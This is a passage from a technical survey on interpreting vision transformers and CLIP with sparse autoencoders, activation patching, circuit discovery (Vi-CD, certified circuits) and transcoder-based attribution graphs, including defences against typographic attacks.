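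$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\sum_{v}\bigl(\tilde{P}_i(v)-P_i(v)\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$ before and after steering. A feature that moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words scores about $1/n$.

In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 (about 11%) scored above 0.10. Around 100 moved nearly all the probability onto one word, as a "dragon" feature did. The rest had little effect or spread the probability over many words, sometimes thousands. Joseph and colleagues suggest that such features may work only in combination with others, or that the vocabulary may lack the right word. The score doesn't measure whether a feature's words are related, so a feature that promoted both "carrot" and "organization" would score well.

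About the same share of CLIP's ordinary neurons as of SAE features were steerable. The SAE's advantage is that it has many more units. A sampled quarter of its features, roughly 12,300, gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words. A quarter of the neurons, only 192, gave access to about 50, which is more words per unit.

Joseph and colleagues then tried removing features that mislead the model. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, hair colour interferes with CLIP's classification of gender. They compared each feature's average activation on pictures with and without blond hair, then zeroed the features that differed most. With the best SAE at the best layer, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Removing neurons chosen the same way raised it to at most 78.9%. The percentages imply a group of 180 pictures, so the gain was six pictures with the SAE and two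 with neurons.

On Waterbirds, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%. Allowing accuracy on other groups to fall by up to four points raised worst-group accuracy to 36.6%. Gandelsman and colleagues gained 25 points on this dataset by removing attention heads, but in a larger model.

The most useful application was defending against typographic attacks, such as writing "tiger" across a picture of something else so that CLIP classifies it as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues removed 495 of the 49,152 features, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. They compared the result with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that learns an extra token for the text encoder.

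| Accuracy under attack | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features removed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance, but the SAE alone beats Defense-Prefix on only one of three benchmarks, by one point. Combining the two methods gives clearly better results on the third benchmark, which suggests that they fix partly different errors.

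### Editing features and tracing their causes

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used features to test explanations of single predictions. They encode an activation $x$ as features $f$, change some of them to get $f'$, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The steps simplify to

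$$x' = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(f'-f).$$

If nobody edits a feature, the activation stays exactly as it was, so reconstruction error can't be responsible for a changed prediction.

In a photograph that CLIP classified as a blue jay, selecting the wing turned up a feature whose top images showed blue feathers. Suppressing that feature changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" feature on every patch made a segmentation model relabel a beach as ground and water, while its labels for the rest of the picture stayed almost the same. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, studied LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP as its image encoder. They found that editing features in the encoder steers what LLaVA writes about a picture.

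These edits are good evidence that some features affect the output in the expected way. They're weaker evidence about features in general, since Stevens and colleagues mostly present selected examples and don't report how often an edit fails.

Editing a feature shows how it affects later layers, but not what activates it. Attention mixes information between patches, so a feature may be active on a patch unrelated to the feature's meaning. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced each activation back through the SAE and the transformer to the input patches responsible for it. For example, a feature they called "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but they traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

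To check the tracing, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added patches one by one. The feature recovered faster when they began with the patches their method ranked highest than with those where the feature was most active. Mostly blank images are unlike CLIP's training images, but both rankings were tested on them.

They also inspected 100 features per layer by hand. Features that activated in the wrong place were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22 of CLIP's ViT-L/14. The judgement is subjective and the sample is small, but the results suggest that activation maps are fairly reliable in early layers and need checking in late ones.

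### Dictionaries that change between runs

Stevens and colleagues also used SAEs to compare models. In CLIP, they found a feature for Brazil, which was active on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. Another feature was active on accidents in both photographs and cartoons. They found no equivalent of either feature in DINOv2, which learns without captions. The closest match to the Brazil feature responded most strongly to ImageNet images of lamps. It's plausible that captions teach a model such concepts. However, a concept missing from one SAE may still be in the model, because a second SAE trained on the same model can learn quite different features.

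Fel and colleagues measured this by training the same SAE several times, changing only the random seed. For two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ of $n$ unit-length features, they looked for the one-to-one matching $\Pi$ with the highest average cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{Stability}(D,D') = \max_{\Pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(D^{\top}\Pi D'\bigr).$$

A TopK SAE on DINOv2 scored 0.54. Fel and colleagues interpret this to mean that, to a first approximation, half the concepts reappear after retraining and half are new. The same average could come from most features changing partially. In either case, an explanation built on one feature may not hold after retraining.

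Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, ties each feature to real data. K-means clustering first reduces the activations to 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W \ge 0,\quad W\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1},\quad \lVert\Lambda\rVert_2^2 \le \delta ,$$

so that every feature is a weighted average of cluster centres plus a small correction. Without the correction, a feature can't point somewhere that no combination of activations does. The relaxed version scored 0.93 for stability and explained 89.3% of the variance, against 89.5% for TopK.

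Part of that gain may come from how the method works rather than from finding the right concepts. The archetypal features resemble one another much more than TopK features do, which makes close matches between two runs easier to find. The stable rank, one measure of how many independent directions a dictionary uses, fell from 142 to 6. In the published code, the dictionary also starts as a set of cluster centres, so runs that share the centres share a starting point.

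Two other benchmarks are less exposed to this problem. Fel and colleagues made collages of four known objects and checked whether each object got its own feature. For a standard ViT, accuracy was 96% with the relaxed archetypal SAE and 83% with TopK. They also compared features with the directions the model's classifier uses. With 32,000 features on the same ViT, the average best match rose from 0.29 to 0.50 with the archetypal SAE. The archetypal SAE seems to find better features, though the stability score alone probably overstates the improvement.

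### Hierarchical SAEs and sparsity from the start

Zaigrajew and colleagues dealt with TopK's fixed limit by training with several limits at once. Their Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each vector with the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on features, and adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_i\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first few features must reconstruct the embedding passably on their own, so they tend to capture broad concepts, and later ones add detail. After training, one can remove the limit on active features and let each image use as many as it needs. On CLIP's final image embeddings, the version that favours small limits left 0.7% of the variance unexplained with 17% of its features active. A TopK SAE left 1.1% unexplained with 10% active, and a ReLU SAE left 0.4% with 35% active. The version that favours small limits therefore offers a better compromise between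 reconstruction and sparsity, but it is less sparse than the TopK SAE, and with a dictionary of thousands of features, 17% still means hundreds of active features or more per image.

CLIP's final embeddings place images and captions in the same space, but Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that most features were active for only one of the two, rather than for both a picture of a dog and the word "dog", for example. Some image features and text features were linked, however. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) proposes a training method that encourages an image and a caption with the same meaning to activate similar sets of features.

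Qin and colleagues trained a sparse version of CLIP from scratch, without a separate SAE. They added a ReLU to the last layer, which makes every output non-negative, and greatly expanded the output, to 55,296 dimensions. They used no reconstruction loss or sparsity penalty. The sparsity comes from CLIP's ordinary objective, which lowers the similarity between mismatched images and captions. Because all entries are non-negative, any feature active in both vectors raises their similarity, so the model can separate a mismatched pair only by having the two vectors share as few active features as possible.

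In smaller experiments, enlarging the output helped only when the ReLU was present, and adding an explicit sparsity penalty or a TopK limit lowered accuracy. Qin and colleagues suspect these methods force sparsity too early in training.

The full-size model, a ViT-L/14 trained on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs, had 0.66% of its features active. Its ImageNet accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 78.0% for a dense baseline, but its average over six classification benchmarks was slightly higher, at 75.6% against 75.1%. It was worse at matching images with captions, ranking the right caption first 59.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the dense model. This may be because it concentrates on the main subject, while captions mention several things.

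To compare interpretability, Qin and colleagues measured how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. A sparser version of their model scored 0.559 on ImageNet, the *Prisma* SAE 0.519, and the dataset as a whole 0.485. The *Prisma* SAE was trained on a smaller encoder, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. More importantly, Sparse CLIP makes only the final embedding sparse. It can't be used to explain existing CLIP models, and its inner layers remain as hard to interpret as those of an ordinary CLIP model.

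### The negative results from language models

Researchers working on language models have become more doubtful about SAEs. Qin and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that classifiers trained on SAE features had no consistent advantage over classifiers trained on the original activations. They also cite Farrell and colleagues (2024), who got a similar result when they used SAEs to make a model unlearn information.

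The vision results look better than the language-model results partly because the comparisons are easier. Joseph and colleagues compared steering SAE features with steering individual neurons, and Fel and colleagues compared SAEs mostly with other ways of learning a dictionary. The language-model studies tested whether SAEs beat a simpler method on a practical task. The closest equivalent in vision is the defence against typographic attacks, where the SAE roughly tied with a method designed for that task. The edits to the blue jay and the beach have no such baseline. Since each edit adds a multiple of one vector to the activations, a direction learned from labelled pictures of blue feathers might work equally well.

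To find a labelled direction, however, a researcher must first think of the property, such as blue feathers. SAEs seem most useful for finding features that nobody had thought to look for, such as the one for the word "MILK". Researchers can then test these features by other means.

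## Activation patching and circuit discovery with images

A photograph has no single token to swap, so activation patching needs a second picture in which something else replaces the object being studied. Because patching compares the model's runs on the two pictures, it can only find components whose output differs between them. Some of those components may be responding to the replacement rather than to the missing object.

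### What to put in the object's place

Noise is the easiest replacement. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds strong Gaussian noise to every visual token at the input, enough to reduce accuracy to chance, and then restores one component at a time. If $\Delta$ is the correct answer's logit minus the incorrect answer's, a component's indirect effect is

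$$\mathrm{IE} = \Delta_{\mathrm{patched}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{corrupt}} .$$

Causal tracing of image generators also works by corrupting the input and restoring activations. Adding noise to every token removes the background along with the object, so a high score shows that a component carries useful visual information, but not which part of the image that information came from. The noisy input is also unlike anything in the model's training data.

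Plain black or white images are an alternative to noise. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the three by restoring the activations at the text positions and counting how often the right answer comes back. For questions about location and relations between objects, the rate was about 95% to 97% with all three. For questions about recognising objects, it was 82% with noise and 92% with black or white. That ten-point difference is large, although the paper describes the result as robust to the type of corruption.

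Blurring an image preserves its colours and layout, and often the model's classification too. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a convolutional network classified 78% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and still 57% after a mild blur. A blur heavy enough to hide the object would make the picture unnatural.

Both images in a matched pair can be natural. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) uses pictures with known subjects, objects and actions to form pairs that differ in a chosen respect, and also tries generating such pairs. The backgrounds may still differ, but the paper argues that this matters little because image encoders are robust to small changes in an object's context. That seems optimistic, since Vilas and colleagues found that background patches often encode the object's class.

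The last option is to segment the object, delete it and have an inpainting model fill the hole. This keeps the original background and produces a plausible picture. But it can leave the object's shadow behind, and the model may add things that weren't in the photograph.

### Circuits made of neurons

An early automated search for visual circuits did without a second picture. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, scored each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by its gradient effect on the later one:

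$$\mathrm{attr}(m,n) = |a_m|\cdot\frac{\partial \lVert a_n\rVert}{\partial a_m} .$$

They averaged the scores over pictures of one concept, picked the top $k$ neurons in each layer, and swept back and forth through the layers until the selection stopped changing. With 100 pictures of cars and $k = 5$, this recovered every neuron in the InceptionV1 car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand, plus several more car detectors.

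To test whether circuits affect the network's output, Rajaram and colleagues trained the network on composite pictures, each combining objects from two ImageNet classes, such as a sports car and a loafer. They then disabled the sports-car circuit by setting its activations to zero. When the network was shown a sports car with a loafer, its predictions were spread about equally across all the classes that included a loafer. Disabling neurons selected by the size of their weights, as in the manual method, had almost no effect.

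The method returns one circuit per set of pictures, and *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) argues that this merges concepts which should be separate. The method also selects neurons, not connections, so it can't distinguish a neuron's role in one circuit from its role in another.

### Vi-CD, edge by edge

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for connections between components instead. Their method, Vi-CD, adapts an automated search that Conmy and colleagues developed for language models. It treats a vision transformer as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output logits. An edge connects a component that writes to the residual stream with a later one that reads from it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can change what one component receives from another without changing the other terms.

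A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $O(L^2H^2)$ edges. With 12 layers of 12 heads, it has 11,611 edges if each head has a single input. Vi-CD reduces this to 2,041 by merging the inputs of all the heads in a layer into one attention-input node, while each head still sends its output separately. As a result, a circuit no longer shows which head in the receiving layer used the information.

Let $x$ be a photograph and $\tilde{x}$ its inpainted version. A component $v$ then receives

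$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u\to v}\bigl(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\bigr),$$

where $r_u$ is what component $u$ writes, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. For a cut early in the network to affect the output, each component has to compute $r_u(x)$ from its own patched input. The search goes as follows:

1. Take 128 photographs of one class that the model classifies correctly, with their inpainted versions.
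2. Start with every edge in the circuit.
3. Switch one edge to its inpainted value and measure the change in the target class's logit.
4. If the change is below a threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat for the remaining edges.
6. Measure the circuit's faithfulness, meaning the accuracy that remains when only its edges carry activations from the photograph.

Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold for each class so that the circuit keeps over 80% of the model's performance. For tabby cats in ViT-B, the threshold was about 0.02.

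In a two-layer toy model, the first layer has a head A that responds to a cat's ears, a head B that responds to its stripes and a head C that responds to the sofa underneath. A and B each send 1 to an MLP in the second layer, which adds these inputs to get $s$ and writes $3\min(s,1)$ to the cat logit. C writes 0.5 directly to the logit, bringing it to 3.5. Inpainting the image removes the cat but leaves the sofa.

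| Edge, in order of testing | Value from photograph | Value from inpainted image | Cat logit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → logit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 → 3.5 | drop |
| A → MLP | 1 | 0 | 3.5 → 3.5 | drop |
| B → MLP | 1 | 0 | 3.5 → 0.5 | keep |
| MLP → logit | 3 | 0 | 3.5 → 0.5 | keep |

The search drops A only because B is enough by itself. If it had tested B first, it would have dropped B and kept A. It drops C because the sofa is in both pictures, even though the model uses the sofa as evidence.

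### Why the gradient shortcut did badly

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching's gradient estimate to every edge at once. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Żukowska and colleagues adapted both methods to the same graph.

On a ViT-B trained to classify ImageNet, Vi-CD's circuits reached almost perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing edges at random. On OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open reproduction of CLIP, the other methods also had to keep a much larger share of the edges than Vi-CD before their accuracy rose above a low level.

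Language models have sometimes given the opposite result. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites work in which attribution patching outperformed automated search. The toy model suggests one possible reason for the difference. When A and B are both active, $s = 2$ and the MLP's output is flat, so the gradient is zero. EAP therefore gives both edges a score of zero and drops them, and its circuit no longer detects the cat. EAP-IG also samples points where $s$ is below 1, so it gives each edge a score of 1.5 and keeps both, producing a circuit that works but is larger than necessary. This matches the order of the real results, but the experiments don't test whether redundancy caused them.

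The gradient methods need much less computation than Vi-CD, which has to test about 2,000 edges for each class. Vi-CD's circuits show where information travels, but not what it represents. As *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out, attention heads are often polysemantic, which is why other researchers build circuits from sparse features and correct the gradients.

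### What a class circuit contains

A 200-edge circuit for the class "zebra" contains the connections that must carry activations from the original picture for the model to predict "zebra". The other edges carry activations from the same picture with the zebra painted out, so the circuit does not recognise zebras by itself.

Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps connections that only carry background information out of the circuit. That's reasonable for studying how the model processes the object, but it makes the method poor at detecting whether a model relies on the background. A class circuit can also look faithful partly because the background still contributes to the model's output.

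Inpainting also adds differences of its own. If the filled area is unusually smooth, or the inpainted picture has no main subject, the circuit can include edges that respond to smoothness or to the presence of any subject. Averaging over 128 images should cancel out accidents in individual pictures, such as an invented bush, but not differences that inpainting introduces every time.

Żukowska and colleagues measured the similarity between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. In OpenCLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi were much more alike than those for a corgi and a revolver, and the revolver's circuit was closest to those for rifles. This is some evidence that the circuits reflect the class. Inpainting artefacts alone probably wouldn't produce this pattern, although removing dogs from images tends to leave similar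 holes in similar backgrounds.

When the researchers searched for circuits that classify two classes, most of the edges belonged to both classes' individual circuits. They conclude that the model reuses the same pathways to tell the classes apart. The overlap could also mean that much of each class circuit handles foreground objects in general. A good control would be to paste the cat back onto the inpainted background and compare that picture with one that has a dog pasted in the same place. Both pictures would contain the same inpainting, so the comparison would exclude edges that respond only to the inpainting.

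### How much a circuit depends on its pictures

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class with different samples of 128 photographs. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, which means two circuits of equal size would share 75% to 89% of their edges. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy, since several overlapping circuits can do the same job, as A and B can in the toy model. Sampling error must also contribute, because the circuits became steadily more alike as the samples grew from 8 to 128 images.

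Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee against this kind of variation. Their procedure works with different circuit-discovery methods:

1. Delete each image from the class's dataset with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}$.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining images.
3. Repeat 1,000 times with different deletions.
4. Keep a component only if a statistical test shows that its probability of being selected is above $\tau$.

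With 99.9% confidence, the components that pass would still pass after any $r$ additions, removals or replacements in the dataset, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor .$$

The main vision experiments used $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\mathrm{del}} = 0.6$, which gives $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers a change to one image out of 50. Raising $p_{\mathrm{del}}$ to 0.99 gives $r = 59$, but each run then uses only about one image in a hundred. That setting worked once the dataset had 1,000 images per class.

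The guarantee also doesn't protect against a bias present throughout the dataset. If almost every crocodile is next to water, a neuron that responds to water will survive almost every deletion. The procedure did, however, remove some incidental features. For digital watches, the rejected neurons mostly responded to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with a watch.

On the convolutional network ResNet-101, certification raised the circuits' peak accuracy from 83% to 95% with about half as many neurons. On ViT-B/16, it changed peak accuracy by at most about two percentage points. All these figures come from images of the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. This may explain why the certified circuits scored 94% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, while the full ResNet-101 classified only 7%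 of them correctly. The circuits are unlikely to contain more information about crocodiles than the network they come from. Removing the neurons for competing classes probably made the correct class easier to output.

Vi-CD's accuracy figures have the same weakness. Żukowska and colleagues partly address it by merging the circuits for two classes and testing the merged circuit on pictures of both. They report that the merged circuits could classify these pictures.

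Certifying Vi-CD's circuits would be difficult. Anani and colleagues reduce computation by saving scores for each image and reusing them in all 1,000 runs, but Vi-CD's sequential search has to start again whenever the dataset changes. Certification could also remove redundant edges that the circuit needs. If either edge A or edge B were enough to detect a cat, and half the runs kept A while the other half kept B, neither would come near the 95% threshold, and the certified circuit would no longer detect the cat.

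### Removing the circuit that reads text

Typographic attacks provide much cleaner pairs, since a photograph with a word written on it differs from the original only in the writing. Rajaram and colleagues used CLIP to classify traffic lights as red or green when text in the picture named the other colour. Accuracy was 3%, so CLIP almost always gave the colour named in the text. They then used 50 images to find a text circuit and disabled it by removing 6% of the edges in one layer, which raised accuracy to 87%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model must have been using the colour of the light.

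Żukowska and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on OpenCLIP, using 13 words that were effective at fooling it. They ran Vi-CD with the attacked picture in the role of the photograph and the original in the role of the inpainted version. For each component in the resulting circuit, they computed the average difference $v$ that the text made to its output, then subtracted that direction from new activations $h$:

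$$h' = h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)v .$$

They chose the strength $\alpha$ to cut the attack's success rate by about 90%, so the important result is the effect on accuracy.

| Type of text | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
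| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

The defence barely reduced clean accuracy for the first two types, but reduced it by seven points for text around the border. Random edges gave a much weaker defence, and edges chosen from outside the circuit generally gave none until accuracy had started to collapse. The circuit therefore locates components that carry the text. The result is weaker evidence for the individual edges, because the subtraction changes a component's whole output, not just what it sends along one connection.

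In a related test, Żukowska and colleagues asked the model to match harmless pictures to captions from RoCOCO, an existing benchmark in which some captions contain added danger words, such as the names of weapons. The model chose a manipulated caption 11.7% of the time. Steering with weapon circuits reduced this to about 5%, but steering with random circuits also reduced it, to about 9%.

### Pictures drawn to fit the patches

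*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) makes activation patching easier by using custom-made images of simple coloured shapes, each of which fits exactly within one image patch or a block of four. This lets researchers replace an object's tokens much as they would replace a word.

In the first task, a ViT had to decide whether two objects had the same shape and colour. In the second, it had to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, for example whether both pairs were mismatched. CLIP and DINOv2 models scored at least 97% on both tasks after fine-tuning.

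In CLIP, attention heads in the first half of the network mostly connected patches of the same object. Around layer 6, attention shifted to the other object and the background. Lepori and colleagues took this as a sign that the model works in two stages, first representing each object and then comparing them, and used patching to test the idea.

For the first stage, they looked for one subspace of the residual stream that held only colour and another that held only shape. They could then copy an object's colour from one picture to an object in another, changing the model's answer from "different" to "same" without affecting shape. This worked in the early layers and failed from layer 5 on, presumably because the model had already used the information. Because the method optimises the subspace to make the swap succeed, it can find directions the model doesn't normally use, but a control experiment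 supported the result.

To test the second stage, the researchers replaced both objects' colours or shapes with artificial vectors. The comparison still worked fairly well on sums of real colour or shape vectors, less well on mixtures of them, and not at all on random vectors. So the model had not simply memorised the objects, but its comparison did not generalise to all vectors.

In the task with two pairs, a single direction represented "same" and another represented "different". Adding one of these directions at layer 5 reliably reversed the model's judgement of a pair. In later layers, a linear probe could still decode the judgement accurately, but adding the direction no longer changed the answer. A probe alone would have given the wrong impression of where the model uses this information.

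Not every model had the two stages. DINO showed no clear transition on the second task, and neither did a ViT trained from scratch on the first. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data may explain the difference between pretrained models. They also trained ViTs from scratch with two extra objectives. One rewarded separate representations of shape and colour, and the other rewarded attention within objects first and between them later. On the first task, either objective raised test accuracy from 76.5% to about 94%. On the second, the model stayed close to chance with either one alone and reached 94.1% with both. The model trained with both scored 77.4% on combinations of shape and colour missing from its training data, so it had learned only part of the general rule even with both stages in place.

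## Transcoders and feature-level circuit tracing

Circuit tracing builds circuits from sparse features instead of attention heads and MLPs. It produces an attribution graph, whose edges estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

Researchers developed circuit tracing on language models, mostly with short prompts. An image has many more tokens than these prompts, so most work on vision transformers simplifies the graph by averaging over patches or leaving out attention. These shortcuts make the graphs small enough to read but limit what they can explain.

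### How to compute an edge

A transcoder feature has two learned vectors. The encoder vector $f_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines how strongly the feature responds to an MLP's input. The decoder vector $f_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is what the feature adds to the residual stream when it is active. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, a paper on language models, give the contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ on the same token as

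$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\bigl(f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s}\cdot f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}\bigr),$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. Only $a_s$ depends on the input, since the dot product is fixed once the transcoders are trained.

In a residual stream with two coordinates, a "green" feature might have activation 4 and decoder vector $(1, 0)$, and a later "apple" feature on the same patch might have encoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product of the two vectors is 0.6, so the edge from "green" to "apple" has weight $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$.

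This assumes that the green vector stays on its patch and reaches the later layer unchanged. Any attention layers in between can also transform it and copy it to other patches. The full formula therefore includes a Jacobian $J$, which measures how a small change in the stream at the source's layer and patch changes the stream at the target's:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}\cdot\bigl(J f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s}\bigr).$$

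Suppose one attention head lies between the two features, and its value-output matrix swaps the coordinates, turning $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$. If the green patch attends to itself with weight 0.5, the edge on that patch becomes $4 \times (0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8) = 4.0$. A neighbouring patch that attends to the green one with weight 0.25 receives $4 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.8$.

The Jacobian treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants. Within that approximation, the incoming edges and fixed bias terms add up exactly to the target's input, as long as the graph includes an error node for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The edges therefore leave out any effect a feature has on where a head attends. We also can't infer the effect of deleting the green feature from its edge of 4.0, because later layers may compensate, so measuring that effect requires an intervention.

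Since the dot products don't depend on the input, they can be used to look for circuits directly in the weights, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues caution that many of these connections are noise. They keep only the unusually large connections, then check that the tokens these point to activate the feature.

### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses SAEs instead of transcoders. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at every layer of a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, labelled 6,600 features by hand, and connected features in neighbouring layers. The importance of the edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ is

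$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u').$$

Here $m$ is the target class's logit minus the average logit of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. The formula estimates how much $u$ affects the output through $d$. The middle factor covers a whole transformer block, including attention and the MLP.

A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so a single edge between two features stands for $197^2 = 38{,}809$ pairs of tokens. Averaging each feature over all tokens and computing only the summed effect requires one backward pass per later feature, instead of one per feature and token. This is about 200 times faster and takes a few seconds per image.

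One method of finding a circuit starts with the $k$ features in the last layer that matter most to the class. In the layer before, it picks the $k$ features with the strongest edges into those already chosen, and so on back to the first layer. Earlier methods ranked features by their total effect on everything downstream, which can favour features that matter to other parts of the network.

Attention and layer normalisation can distort gradients in a ViT, so the researchers also extended LibraGrad, which corrects gradients by removing or rescaling some of the backward paths, to SAE features. The table shows faithfulness, in percent, over 1,500 ImageNet images.

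| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Naïve feature circuit | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| With edge-based selection | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| With corrected gradients as well | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Both improvements, but neurons instead of features | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the gradients, especially in CLIP. Żukowska and colleagues used uncorrected gradients for edge attribution patching, which may be another reason their results were poor.

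### What the faithfulness score measures

To score a circuit $C$, the researchers set every feature outside it to its median and compute

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. The score is 0 with no features and 1 with all of them. They repeat this for eleven circuit sizes, from none of the features to all of them, and report the area under the resulting curve. So 94.1% doesn't mean that a small circuit reproduces 94.1% of the model's behaviour.

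The area probably depends mostly on very large circuits, since the largest sizes are 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the features. Random circuits of neurons score almost exactly 25%, which is the area on a linear axis if half the neurons recover nothing and all of them recover everything. This suggests that the axis is linear, in which case circuits with up to 1% of the features can account for at most one percentage point of the score. A score of 94.1% would fit a curve that rises steadily to full faithfulness at about 12% of the features, which is hundreds per layer. The researchers interpret circuits with only three features per layer, so the scores are useful for comparing methods but provide little evidence about whether those small circuits are faithful.

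The researchers also cap $F$ at 1. A circuit can exceed 1 if it leaves out features that favour other classes, and without the cap, an overshoot at one circuit size could make up for a shortfall at another. But a circuit that overshoots then gets a perfect score, even though it doesn't behave like the model.

Faithfulness depends only on the final output, so the researchers added a causality score for the connections inside the circuit. They remove the selected features in one layer and measure how far the activations of the selected features in later layers fall. Averaged over layers and summarised across circuit sizes in the same way, the drop is 54.5% for ViT, 54.8% for DINOv2 and 53.8% for CLIP, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The selected features therefore do influence later ones, but much of the later activity comes from elsewhere, such as features outside the circuit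 or information that the SAEs missed.

Good internal connections don't guarantee a good explanation of the output either. A reimplementation of Rajaram and colleagues' neuron-selection method for SAE features scored equally well or slightly better on causality (57.2% for ViT), but only 56.3% on faithfulness.

### What averaging and skipping attention cost

In a circuit for one photograph of a Granny Smith apple, green-colour features dominate up to layer 5, a round-shape feature appears in layer 6 and becomes "round fruit" by layer 8, and layer 9 has a feature specific to Granny Smiths. But because the graph averages over tokens, it can't show whether the green and the roundness were on the same object. A green leaf beside a red apple could produce much the same early nodes. The graph also doesn't separate the CLS token from the patches, so it can't show when information about the apple reached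 the CLS token, which is used for classification.

If a circuit graph skips attention, an edge shows that one feature affects another, but not whether an attention head copied the information from another patch or an MLP computed something new.

The researchers interpreted the Granny Smith graph and the graphs for curve and position features by eye, but they tested some graphs by intervention. The circuit for a freight car contained a graffiti feature, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti. For seven classes known to have misleading cues like this, the researchers identified the misleading feature from the circuit of a single image and disabled it. The model's average score for telling real examples from pictures containing only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. SpuFix, a method that analyses each class's whole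 training set, scored 0.917.

Getting most of that gain from one image per class is impressive. However, the experiment tests individual nodes, so it doesn't show that the edges are correct. Someone who already suspected graffiti might also have found the same feature by searching for features active on graffiti.

### Cross-layer transcoders on CLIP

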